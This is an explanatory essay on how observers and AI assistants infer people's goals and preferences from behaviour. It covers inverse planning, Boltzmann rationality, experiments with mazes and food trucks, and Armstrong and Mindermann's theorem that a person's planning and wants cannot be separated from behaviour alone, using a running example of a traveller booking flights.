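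Suppose an assistant considers two hypotheses about Ana, that she cares about arriving early or that she cares about price. It gives each a prior of 0.5 and sets β to 1. If she cares about arriving early, the direct flight is better than the overnight one by 2 units, and the formula gives a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 0.881, that she books it. If she cares about price, the direct flight is worse by 1 unit, and the probability is e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.269. Ana books the direct flight. Since the priors are equal, the posterior for early arrival is 0.881 ÷ (0.881 + 0.269), or 0.766.

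The result depends on every input. If the assistant had set β to 3, the posterior for early arrival would be about 0.955, because someone who rarely makes mistakes would hardly ever book the direct flight if they cared about price. If it had started with a prior of 0.8 for price, perhaps because most customers book the cheapest flight, the posterior would be only 0.45.

A third hypothesis is that Ana is afraid of flying and wants to avoid a second take-off. That would also make the direct flight better by 2.

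| What matters to Ana | Value of direct flight relative to overnight flight | Probability that she books it | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | +2 | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.434 |
| Price | −1 | 0.269 | 0.234 | 0.132 |
| Avoiding a second take-off | +2 | 0.881 | not included | 0.434 |

The booking makes price a less likely motive but cannot distinguish early arrival from fear, because both predict it equally well. Repeating the same choice would not distinguish them either. After two such bookings, the probability of price would fall to about 0.045, while early arrival and fear would each be at about 0.478. Distinguishing them requires evidence that one motive predicts better than the other.

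Beliefs enter the calculation in the same way as goals. Suppose Ana had booked the overnight flight. With the original two hypotheses, the posterior probability that she wants to arrive early would be 0.14. But the app may show the arrival day in small print, and Ana may have thought that both flights landed on Friday night. An observer who includes that possibility has to consider combinations of goals and beliefs. If Ana wanted to arrive early and thought the cheap flight would get her there on Friday, she had good reason to book it, so the booking is much weaker evidence against her wanting to arrive early.

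A less obvious weakness of the formula is that its result depends on how the options are counted. Suppose the app lists the direct flight twice, under two fare names. Each listing counts as an option, so the probability that someone who cares about price books the direct flight rises from 0.269 to 0.424. The posterior for early arrival then falls from 0.766 to 0.688, even though nothing about Ana has changed. Somebody has to decide what counts as a separate option before calculating.

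### Mazes and food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They told sixteen participants to expect videos of intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The alien was a small circle moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers varied the wall, the path and the position of C to make 99 animations, each stopping before the alien reached its goal. Participants picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were in comparison.

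The researchers compared these ratings with several models. The simplest inverse planner assumed one fixed goal, so it could explain a detour only as a mistake. A second allowed the goal to change along the way, and a third allowed the alien to stop somewhere on the way to its goal. A fourth model did not involve planning and assumed that the alien wanted whatever it had last moved towards.

The planner with changing goals fitted people's judgements best, with β set to 2 and a 0.25 probability that the goal would change after each step. In some animations, an alien went around a solid wall and could have been heading for either A or B. In others, the alien took the same path but the wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to B, and people rated B as less likely. They were taking into account what the alien would have done if it had wanted B, which is the kind of "what if things had been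 different?" judgement that Grimm treats as central to understanding.

The aliens could see everything, so the experiment did not test whether people also infer beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) tests this with a scenario in which a hungry student leaves his office to get lunch from a food truck. There are Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks but only two parking spots, one of which is hidden behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be around the corner, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

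Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In the researchers' full model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and plans a route by weighing how much he wants each food against the effort of walking. The researchers compared this model with two versions that each lacked one part, and with a formula based only on how he moved. In a second experiment, viewers could not see three food carts and had to infer their locations from how someone searched for them. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

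| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing any part of the model made it worse at predicting people's judgements about desires, even when the missing part concerned beliefs. This fits the idea that people work out desires and beliefs together. The evidence about beliefs is less clear, because movement cues predicted people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model did. But using those cues required fitting ten weights to people's ratings. In the cart experiment, it required 48 new weights, and the cues still predicted ratings much less well than the full model.

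The researchers also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because no rational walker would have behaved that way. The student was an animated triangle with no desires, so the correlations show only that the model's answers resemble people's, not that either set of answers is right about a real person.

### Mistakes and failed plans

Boltzmann rationality has trouble explaining mistakes such as forgetting one's keys, because the usual version computes the best course from every possible situation and then adds random slips. A random slip might explain why someone takes one step out of the house without their keys and then turns back. But someone who walks all the way to the bus stop before turning back more likely failed to think ahead, and it would be odd to explain the walk as a long series of random slips in the same direction.

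In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the planner looks only a limited distance ahead. It picks a promising partial plan and follows it until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, then plans again. The researchers call these partial plans intentions and cite Bratman. The planner keeps to a decision without reconsidering it at each step, as Bratman says people do, but it has no other projects in which that decision could rule out options.

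An observer can run this planner forwards to test guesses about a person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program keeps several guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Whenever the person moves, it extends each plan by a step and gives more weight to the guesses that match the move. It then drops unlikely guesses, but can bring back a goal it dropped too early. It never has to calculate the perfect route to every goal, which would take too long in larger problems.

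One test was a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. A walker might use its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem and then find a second door that it can't open. Anyone watching can still tell that it wanted the blue gem. Eight people judged the goal at several points along ten paths, six of which involved poor or failed plans. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model did badly on detours. When a walker turned back for a key it had missed, the model still gave a higher probability to the gem that the walker had been approaching, because it treated turning back as a random mistake.

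The pilot study had only eight people, too few to settle much, but the researchers also checked whether the program identified people's actual goals. They had five people act in the gem maze and in a puzzle where the goal was to spell a word with lettered blocks. Three-quarters of the way through, the program ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in the puzzle. Random guessing would have been right in about a third of cases in the maze and a fifth in the puzzle.

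People can also be mistaken about the goal itself, or do something other than what they planned. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues added both possibilities in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021). Their agent might want to spell "pear" but briefly have "paer" in mind, or might have the right plan but drop a block in the wrong place. The model's judgements correlated with those of 18 people in the gem maze (0.87) and 27 people in the word puzzle (0.86).

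In two cases where an agent made a mistake, the Boltzmann model favored the goal that was then easiest to reach. In the first, a walker unlocked the wrong door and shut itself off from the red gem. People became confident that it wanted the red gem, but the model's estimate shifted away from the red gem and towards the yellow one, which the walker could still reach without a key. In the second, an agent stacked "paer". People recognized a misspelled "pear", but the model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from there.

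The fuller model was not always better. In the maze, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on paths that contained only slips. In the word puzzle, the Boltzmann model handled short-sighted plans well, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo them. Alanqary and colleagues also found that people could infer the goals even though they correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time when asked to describe them.

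Suppose Ana first taps the overnight flight, gets as far as the payment page, sees that it lands on Saturday and goes back. A Boltzmann model that scores each tap separately would count the first tap as evidence that price matters to her. A model of someone who looks at price first and checks the details later would treat that tap as very weak evidence, and her going back after seeing the arrival day as much stronger evidence. The difference matters for an assistant meant to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system should not take people's failure to reach their goals as evidence that they never wanted to reach them.

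### Infants and neural networks

Infants also seem to expect actions to have goals, though they can't put their reasoning into words as the adults in these experiments could have. According to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's review of earlier research, six-month-olds treat simple human movements as directed at goals. Infants between six and twelve months old expect even a moving shape to take an efficient route, and to change its route when an obstacle disappears.

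György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, who ran many of these studies, proposed that infants do this without attributing mental states. An infant might assume that actions are efficient and work out the goal, the situation or the action from the other two, without any idea that the actor has beliefs. The researchers called this the *teleological stance*. An infant using it could expect Ana to take the quickest way to the hospital but could not explain why she went there after her father had left.

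Older children can infer a goal from an action that fails. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult repeatedly trying and failing to do something with an object, such as pull apart a small dumbbell. The toddlers never saw the finished act, but when given the object they completed it about as often as toddlers who had seen the adult succeed. They were much less likely to complete it after watching a mechanical device make similar movements. Copying movements can't explain the result, because a toddler who copied exactly would have failed too. To test whether the toddlers simply saw what the object was good for, Meltzoff compared them with others who had handled it without seeing the attempt, and these toddlers completed the act much less often. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite another study, by Felix Warneken and Michael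 Tomasello, in which children of the same age offered to help adults whose plans had failed.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives infants and machines the same test. It shows short animations in which simple shapes move around a grid towards objects. Several scenes establish a pattern, such as which of two objects a shape goes to, and then a final scene shows either an expected or an unexpected outcome. The researchers measure how long infants look at the outcome, because infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. For a neural network, they measure how much the outcome differs from its prediction.

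*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić et al., 2023) compared infants with neural networks. Eleven-month-olds expected the shapes to pursue objects rather than places, and to take efficient routes. The networks did not reproduce these expectations. At the time, this looked like evidence that networks trained on examples lacked something infants either start with or learn very quickly.

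Other researchers have since narrowed that gap. In 2022, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* used a version of inverse planning that learned each shape's preferences and efficiency from the opening scenes, and reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks. The model's designers had built in the idea that agents have goals and plan for them, so the result shows that the idea is useful, but not that a machine could discover it. But in 2024 Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues reported that a neural network, IRENE, beat earlier results on three of the benchmark's five tasks. The early failures of particular networks, trained in particular ways, therefore don't show that neural networks in general can't learn to treat movements as directed at goals.

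### Intentions in video

Inverse planning worked in mazes partly because researchers could list every position and move. Nobody can do that for a video of a kitchen, so recent systems use large models to fill in what researchers used to write by hand.

MMToM-QA, a test that Chuanyang Jin and colleagues published in 2024, combines video and text about a person looking for things in a simulated home. Test-takers choose which of two statements about the person's goals or beliefs is more likely. Sometimes the video and the text each contain evidence missing from the other. People answered about 93% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4V, then a leading model that could take images as input, did no better than guessing. The researchers' own system got about three-quarters right. It turned the video and text into a list of states and actions, then used a small language model to estimate how likely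 each action was under each hypothesis. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the comparison shows that a much smaller model could outperform it when the inference followed the steps of inverse planning.

That system still needed people to decide which mental states to consider. AutoToM, which Zhining Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves more of this decision to a language model. Given a question, the model proposes relevant variables, such as a goal or a belief about where something is, and possible values for them. AutoToM then estimates the probabilities and applies Bayes' rule. If the answer remains uncertain, it adds variables or looks further back in time. Across five benchmarks, it scored higher on average than the language model it used as a component. For Ana's booking, such a system might begin with price and arrival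 time. Because those two explain her choice, it might never consider a fear of flying.

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) goes directly from video to a description of what someone is trying to do. One model generates possible intentions from the video, such as making coffee or heating water for tea, and another selects the one that best explains what the person did. The idea that people imagine possible outcomes and then reason back from them inspired the design, but the system has no explicit planner and does not calculate probabilities with Bayes' rule.

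The selecting model was tested on IntentQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. One example asks about a man who points at a screen to guide a child's attention. The model answered 85.15% of the test questions correctly, compared with 78.49% for people and 57.64% for the best earlier system in the comparison. But a language model that had not seen the videos ("Blind GPT") got 51.55%, when guessing would give 20%. Many of the answers therefore look plausible or implausible from the wording alone, so a high score is only partial evidence that a system can read intentions from what people do.

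The system did much worse when it had to describe the intention itself instead of choosing from five answers. The researchers scored its descriptions on how closely they matched the correct ones in wording and meaning. On the test videos, the full two-step system did no better on any of the four measures than an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model with no special training for the task, though it did beat a version of that model trained to answer directly. These measures are crude, since "make coffee" and "prepare a hot drink" share no words, but the results suggest that choosing an intention from a list is much easier than coming up with one.

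Rahimi and colleagues also treat goals and intentions as interchangeable, on the assumption that the people in the videos are not deceiving anyone or trying to do something impossible. This makes the task manageable but leaves out some of the hardest cases, such as a walker that has locked itself away from its gem, or Ana hurrying to a ward her father has left.

### Whose list, and whose planner?

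Inverse planning compares only the hypotheses it starts with, and their probabilities add up to 1 even if the true one is missing. In the first calculation for Ana, early arrival came out at 0.766 because price was the only alternative. The figure would have been the same if she had really been afraid of a second take-off. Alanqary and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address how people come up with possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can have infinitely many goals, and suggest building them from smaller parts, as a grammar builds sentences. Language models can now propose goals that no programmer wrote down, but the calculation then depends on which goals they propose. An assistant without access to Ana's messages, for example, may never propose a father in hospital as her reason.

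The method also needs a planner that matches the person. Suppose Ana is so exhausted that she books whatever the app recommends, and it recommends the direct flight. A planner that describes her correctly would give the direct flight the same probability whether she cares about early arrival or price, so her booking would leave the probability of each goal at 0.5. The Boltzmann planner would still return 0.766. More observations of her behaviour could rule out some planners, but there is a proof that no amount of observed behaviour can, on its own, separate how a person plans from what they want.

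## Why behaviour alone does not fix what someone wants

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without speculating about their minds. In this approach, called *revealed preference*, people's choices show what they want. If Ana books a direct flight when she could have booked an overnight one, she reveals that she prefers the direct flight. Her choices must be consistent. If she picks one option while a second is available, she must not later pick the second while the first is available, and she must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If she can also rank every pair of options, an economist can give each option a number, its *utility*, so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces much of AI research on human preferences back to this tradition.

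Consistent choices reveal preferences only if people choose what they prefer. Ana has to know what the options are, and the economist has to know which options she saw. If she misses the small print and books a flight that lands too late, the economist will conclude that she prefers to arrive late. If the app always hides the arrival day, she may make the same mistake every time and still satisfy every consistency condition.

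Even when people choose without error, one choice can also fit several motives. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studied people choosing between two ways of paying themselves and a passive second player. Suppose a player picks 3 for each of them over 4 for herself and 1 for the other. She may care how much the other player gets, or she may just dislike inequality. A choice between 3 each and 3 for herself with 5 for the other would help to separate these motives, because only someone who cares about the other player has a reason to pick the second option.

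Stanley and colleagues drew payoffs at random from 625 such games and compared 526 utility functions, because a function with no term for altruism would make generosity look like a dislike of inequality. They found that most people put some weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times more on their own. More varied choices can therefore reduce this kind of ambiguity if the utility function includes the right motive.

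### A planner and a reward

Observing more of a person's choices doesn't help us work out what they want if they might be irrational in some unknown way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They call this complete description of behaviour the person's *policy*, written π. If the person were Ana, watching her longer would teach this observer nothing, because they could already predict everything she would do.

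Armstrong and Mindermann then describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of planning would do exactly what this person does.

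Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This is true because p can simply ignore R and always produce π. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything. Even if she wanted to stay as far from hospitals as possible, some planner would produce a trip to her father's bedside from that preference.

Asking her what she wants doesn't get around the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. Her statement that she wants to see her father is evidence of what she wants only if she knows what she wants and tends to report it honestly, and both of these are assumptions about her planner.

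The assistant could assign probabilities to Ana's goals in the booking calculation because somebody had given it a planner. Without any assumption about which planners are likely, it cannot calculate how probable her behaviour is under each goal. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does for Ana, under some reward function it will fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

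### Why the simplest explanation can be absurd

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference for simplicity, often called Occam's razor, would pick out a sensible pair. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

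They found three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, and a fourth that is about as simple as the sensible one. The table applies them to Ana. p_π is the planner that always produces her policy, and p_g is a "greedy" planner that takes whichever action scores highest at that moment. R_π gives 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. A minus sign before a reward function reverses its scores, and a minus sign before a planner makes the planner treat every score as its opposite.

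| Pair | What Ana wants | How she plans | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair (p, R) | To be with her father by Saturday morning, without wasting money | Fairly well, with some mistakes | Getting her there in time, and telling her if he leaves hospital |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | She would act the same way whatever she wanted | Nothing, because no outcome is better for her than another |
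| (p_g, R_π) | To do each thing she does, for its own sake | Perfectly | Letting her carry on, even when she hurries to a ward her father has left |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To do anything except what she does | She always picks the worst action | Stopping her from booking the direct flight |
| Reversed pair (−p, −R) | To miss Saturday morning and waste money | As badly as she plans well in the first row | Keeping her away from Lisbon |

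At the booking screen, R_π gives the direct flight 1 and the others 0, so a planner that picks the highest score books the direct flight. The reversed function, −R_π, gives the direct flight −1 and the others 0, and a planner that picks the lowest score also books it. All five pairs predict her booking. They also give the same prediction for what she would do if the hospital moved her father to Porto, because they all produce the same policy. The planner in the second row is in effect the complete TABLE, which answered every question about Ana's behaviour without representing a father or a promise.

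Preferring simpler pairs does not rule these out. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so none is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one.

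The sensible pair is probably more complex than the three absurd ones, because it has to specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A sensible account of Ana therefore contains information about whoever wrote it, which can't be inferred from her behaviour.

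The first theorem is fully proved, but the results about simplicity are weaker. A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. They define this precisely but leave the cutoff for code length to judgement, and they call the resulting propositions "semi-formal". They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and support this with evidence like the experiment on prices. In an introduction to Armstrong's informal version of the argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah finds the proof suggestive but adds that it does not clearly extend to the other ways machine learning favours simple models.

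The observer needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about how rational someone is or what they want that can't be learned from observing their behaviour. Some readers of Armstrong's post thought that obvious assumptions would be enough. One had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and thought this ruled out the reversed reward. Armstrong answered that any particular absurdity is easy to rule out, but that many others remain which are simpler than the truth. The reader had also already made a normative assumption, because the sandwich counts against the reversed reward only if making it was not a mistake.

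### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Most researchers assume that people are rational apart from random mistakes, as in the Boltzmann model. This rules out the reversed pair, because someone who usually picks the better option can't want the opposite of what they usually get. The assumption isn't strictly true, though, because many human mistakes are systematic.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People regularly underestimate how long things take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. But a program that attributed the delay to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It could then delete the draft so that the student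 could enjoy writing it again.

The harm a wrong model of a person does depends on how it is wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging one applies to people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. However closely a model matches such a person in every situation, the remaining difference can make the inferred reward badly wrong. But to construct a case where this happens, Hong and colleagues had to give the person a bias towards exactly the actions that the observer happened to see.

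The encouraging result requires that people's choices respond smoothly to what they want. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause them to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c is larger when the person's choices depend more sharply on what they want. If D halves, the largest possible error halves too.

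Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game. A program had to infer the landing pad's location from how they flew. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. When the program modelled them as near-perfect pilots, it put the pad in the wrong place, but its estimate improved steadily as its model of them became more accurate.

This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best once the model of the person is correct. They could also check each estimate against the pad's true position. An assistant can't check its estimate of Ana's wants this way, and can't tell how wrong its model of her is. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

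An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose the assistant thinks the app offered Ana a faster train, but the page listing it never loaded. The assistant will then take her booking as evidence that she doesn't care about arriving early. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), in the most extreme case a robot takes a person's choice for the worst one available and so learns the opposite of what they want.

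A person's biases can even help an observer who knows about them work out what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

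### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody knows which biases a person has, a program might learn them along with what the person wants. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or too cautious. The researchers used a neural network to model how the simulated people planned, and adjusted both the network and the reward functions to match what they did. They then measured how well somebody would do by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible result.

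Assuming everyone was a perfect planner gave 67.0% on average, and assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7%. A program that first learned the planner from tasks with given rewards reached 89.5%. Another program was given no rewards but started with a near-perfect planner and adjusted it, and it reached 86.4%. Without that starting point, the same method reached only 2.6%.

The program that scored 2.6% predicted behaviour better than the version that started from a near-perfect planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the other version. It had learned a planner and a reward that together matched what people did, but the reward was almost useless for helping them. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, occurring in a working program.

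Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, and the program that had seen known rewards recovered 86.9%. But when people made random mistakes, the exact planner recovered only 8.7% and the learned one recovered 91.4%. Shah and colleagues suggest a middle way that combines learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

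Both successful programs relied on the normative assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also relied on the person planning well, and the other on knowing already what the person wanted in some of the tasks. To use the latter method for Ana, her assistant would need trips on which it already knew what she wanted.

### Mistakes as a sensible use of limited thought

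Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume *resource rationality*, which explains people's mistakes by treating much apparently irrational behaviour as a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. The planner in the gem maze reflects this approach because it looked only a limited distance ahead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this standard forgiving because it allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions people have thought about, such as a booking Ana makes after an evening of comparing flights. They suggest that the standard, unlike a preference for simple explanations, "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

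It seems to exclude most of the absurd pairs. If Ana wanted nothing, spending an evening on flight times would be a waste of effort. If she wanted to miss Saturday morning, it would make no sense to think so hard about how to get there. But (p_g, R_π) is harder to exclude. Under that pair, Ana wants to do each thing she does for its own sake, so she needs hardly any thought to choose well. An observer can reject it only by also assuming something about her wants, such as that people rarely want to tap a particular button for its own sake.

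Armstrong and Mindermann had already doubted that anyone could do this kind of analysis in practice. They also objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. That objection applies to versions that explain biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment, but less to a planner that simply includes a penalty for thinking. Somebody must still decide how large that penalty is for Ana. If the assistant overestimates it, it will dismiss a considered choice as a short cut.

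### People who are still learning

An observer may also be watching someone who doesn't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film service user who tries several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. In the paper's model, the person learns how rewarding each choice was and gradually chooses better, while the observer sees only the choices.

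Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret learner*, a person whose average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can find out what this person likes best by predicting that their latest choice is the best one. Over time, these predictions do almost as well as the person's own choices. But the researchers prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how the person values the other options.

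The proof uses someone who makes the same choice every time. Suppose Ana always flies with one airline. She may love it and dislike the others, or she may find them all equally good, and she is a no-regret learner in either case. Her bookings are the same in both cases, so any estimate of her preferences must be wrong by some fixed amount in at least one of them, however many bookings the observer sees. This would matter if her airline went on strike, because the assistant would not know whether she cared which of the others she took.

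The other kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. This person keeps making mistakes, and the mistakes reveal how they rank the options. Suppose that over many trips Ana takes three airlines 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If β is 1, the first airline is better for her than the second by the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 30, or 0.69 units, and the second is better than the third by 1.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates made this way from a person's choices become accurate on average as long as the person learns fast enough.

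But the observer has to know β. If it were 2, both differences would be half as large. How often Ana chooses each airline must also depend on how much she likes it, and not on one of them flying to Lisbon only on Fridays. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't capture the limits of human thought, because its estimates eventually become perfect. They also leave open what an observer could learn by acting as well as watching. For example, the assistant could offer Ana a different airline and see what she does.

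### Assumptions from human text

Stuart Russell questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. He pointed to a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov had been trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed, but replied that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, to encourage her, and had sometimes won anyway. The moves alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. An observer also has to know what a public match for $700,000 means to people, and what a game with a child means.

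Armstrong thinks that large language models can supply this knowledge. People constantly describe one another's actions, aims and mistakes, so a model trained on their writing picks up the assumptions they use. He tried this with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He described Kasparov making a poor queen move against Deep Blue and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. The answer was that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, the answer was that he probably cared more about encouraging her.

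The demonstration was informal and used few examples, but it shows how the approach avoids the theorem. The model gets its assumptions from what people have written about winning, money and children, not from Kasparov's moves. Similarly, a model told only that Ana's father was in hospital could guess why she avoided the overnight flight, because people have written a lot about visiting sick parents.

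Armstrong adds a caveat about *grounding*, the connection between words and the things they refer to. The model works with descriptions of behaviour and goals, so it may write sensibly about human flourishing but, when it has to act, apply "human" or "flourishing" to things that people wouldn't. People also haven't agreed on what these words mean in every future situation, so the model would have to extend them as people would. If Ana tells her assistant to get her there "in time", it has to connect those words to an actual clock and the ward's visiting hours.

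One reader objected that few texts say what someone did and what this shows they wanted, and that people's goals are hard to put into words. The texts also contain conflicting assumptions. If Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, a model trained on both can produce either explanation, and someone still has to decide which to use for Ana.

### Charity

Philosophers had studied a similar problem long before. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and would move, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He answered with constraints on any acceptable interpretation. Under his *rationalization principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under his *principle of charity*, Karl should believe and want roughly what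 he ought to, given the life he has led. This allows for mistakes that his history makes understandable.

Lewis's two principles serve as normative assumptions, and Ana's case shows why both are necessary. The rationalization principle is an assumption about her planner. It excludes the reversed pair, which gives her every reason not to go to Lisbon. But it doesn't exclude (p_g, R_π), because if she wants to do each thing she does for its own sake, all of it is reasonable. Charity is an assumption about her wants, so it does exclude that pair. Nothing in her life would make tapping "direct flight" worth wanting for itself, whereas her father's illness makes it easy to understand why she wants to be in Lisbon.

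Donald Davidson arrived at the principle of charity by thinking about language. Suppose a visitor who knows no Portuguese hears a nurse in Lisbon say "teve alta" whenever a patient packs and goes home. If the nurse is usually right about her patients, the words probably mean the patient has been discharged. If she were always wrong, they could mean the patient is staying. The visitor can't work out what the nurse means without assuming something about what she believes, just as nobody can work out what Ana wants without assuming something about how she plans. Davidson's solution was to assume that speakers are mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpreters had no choice about this, because a creature that was mostly wrong and inconsistent by those standards would give us no grounds for saying it had beliefs at all.

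Daniel Dennett called a similar strategy for prediction the *intentional stance*. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. He thought this can be worthwhile even for a chess computer, which is too complicated for an opponent to predict from its circuits.

Charity can also mislead if it relies on the interpreter's own standards. An assistant designed by people who think it foolish to pay much more for a direct flight might treat Ana's booking as a mistake and offer to correct it. Lewis's version is safer here because the interpreter considers what Ana's own life would lead her to want. But someone still has to judge that, and people from different cultures will judge it differently.

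### Is there a fact about what Ana wants?

These philosophers disagree about whether an interpretation of a person can be wrong even if it fits everything the person would ever do. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. He held that the patterns in behaviour are real, but that two interpretations might capture them equally well, and then no deeper fact would make one of them correct. Davidson also accepted some indeterminacy, and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Lewis was less willing to accept it. If two really different interpretations perfectly satisfied every known constraint, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

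Davidson's comparison fits differences that don't matter, such as doubling all of Ana's rewards, but not the reversed pair, because an assistant that chose the wrong one would keep her away from her father. Davidson can reply that charity excludes the reversed pair, but then the correct answer about Ana depends partly on a principle of interpretation.

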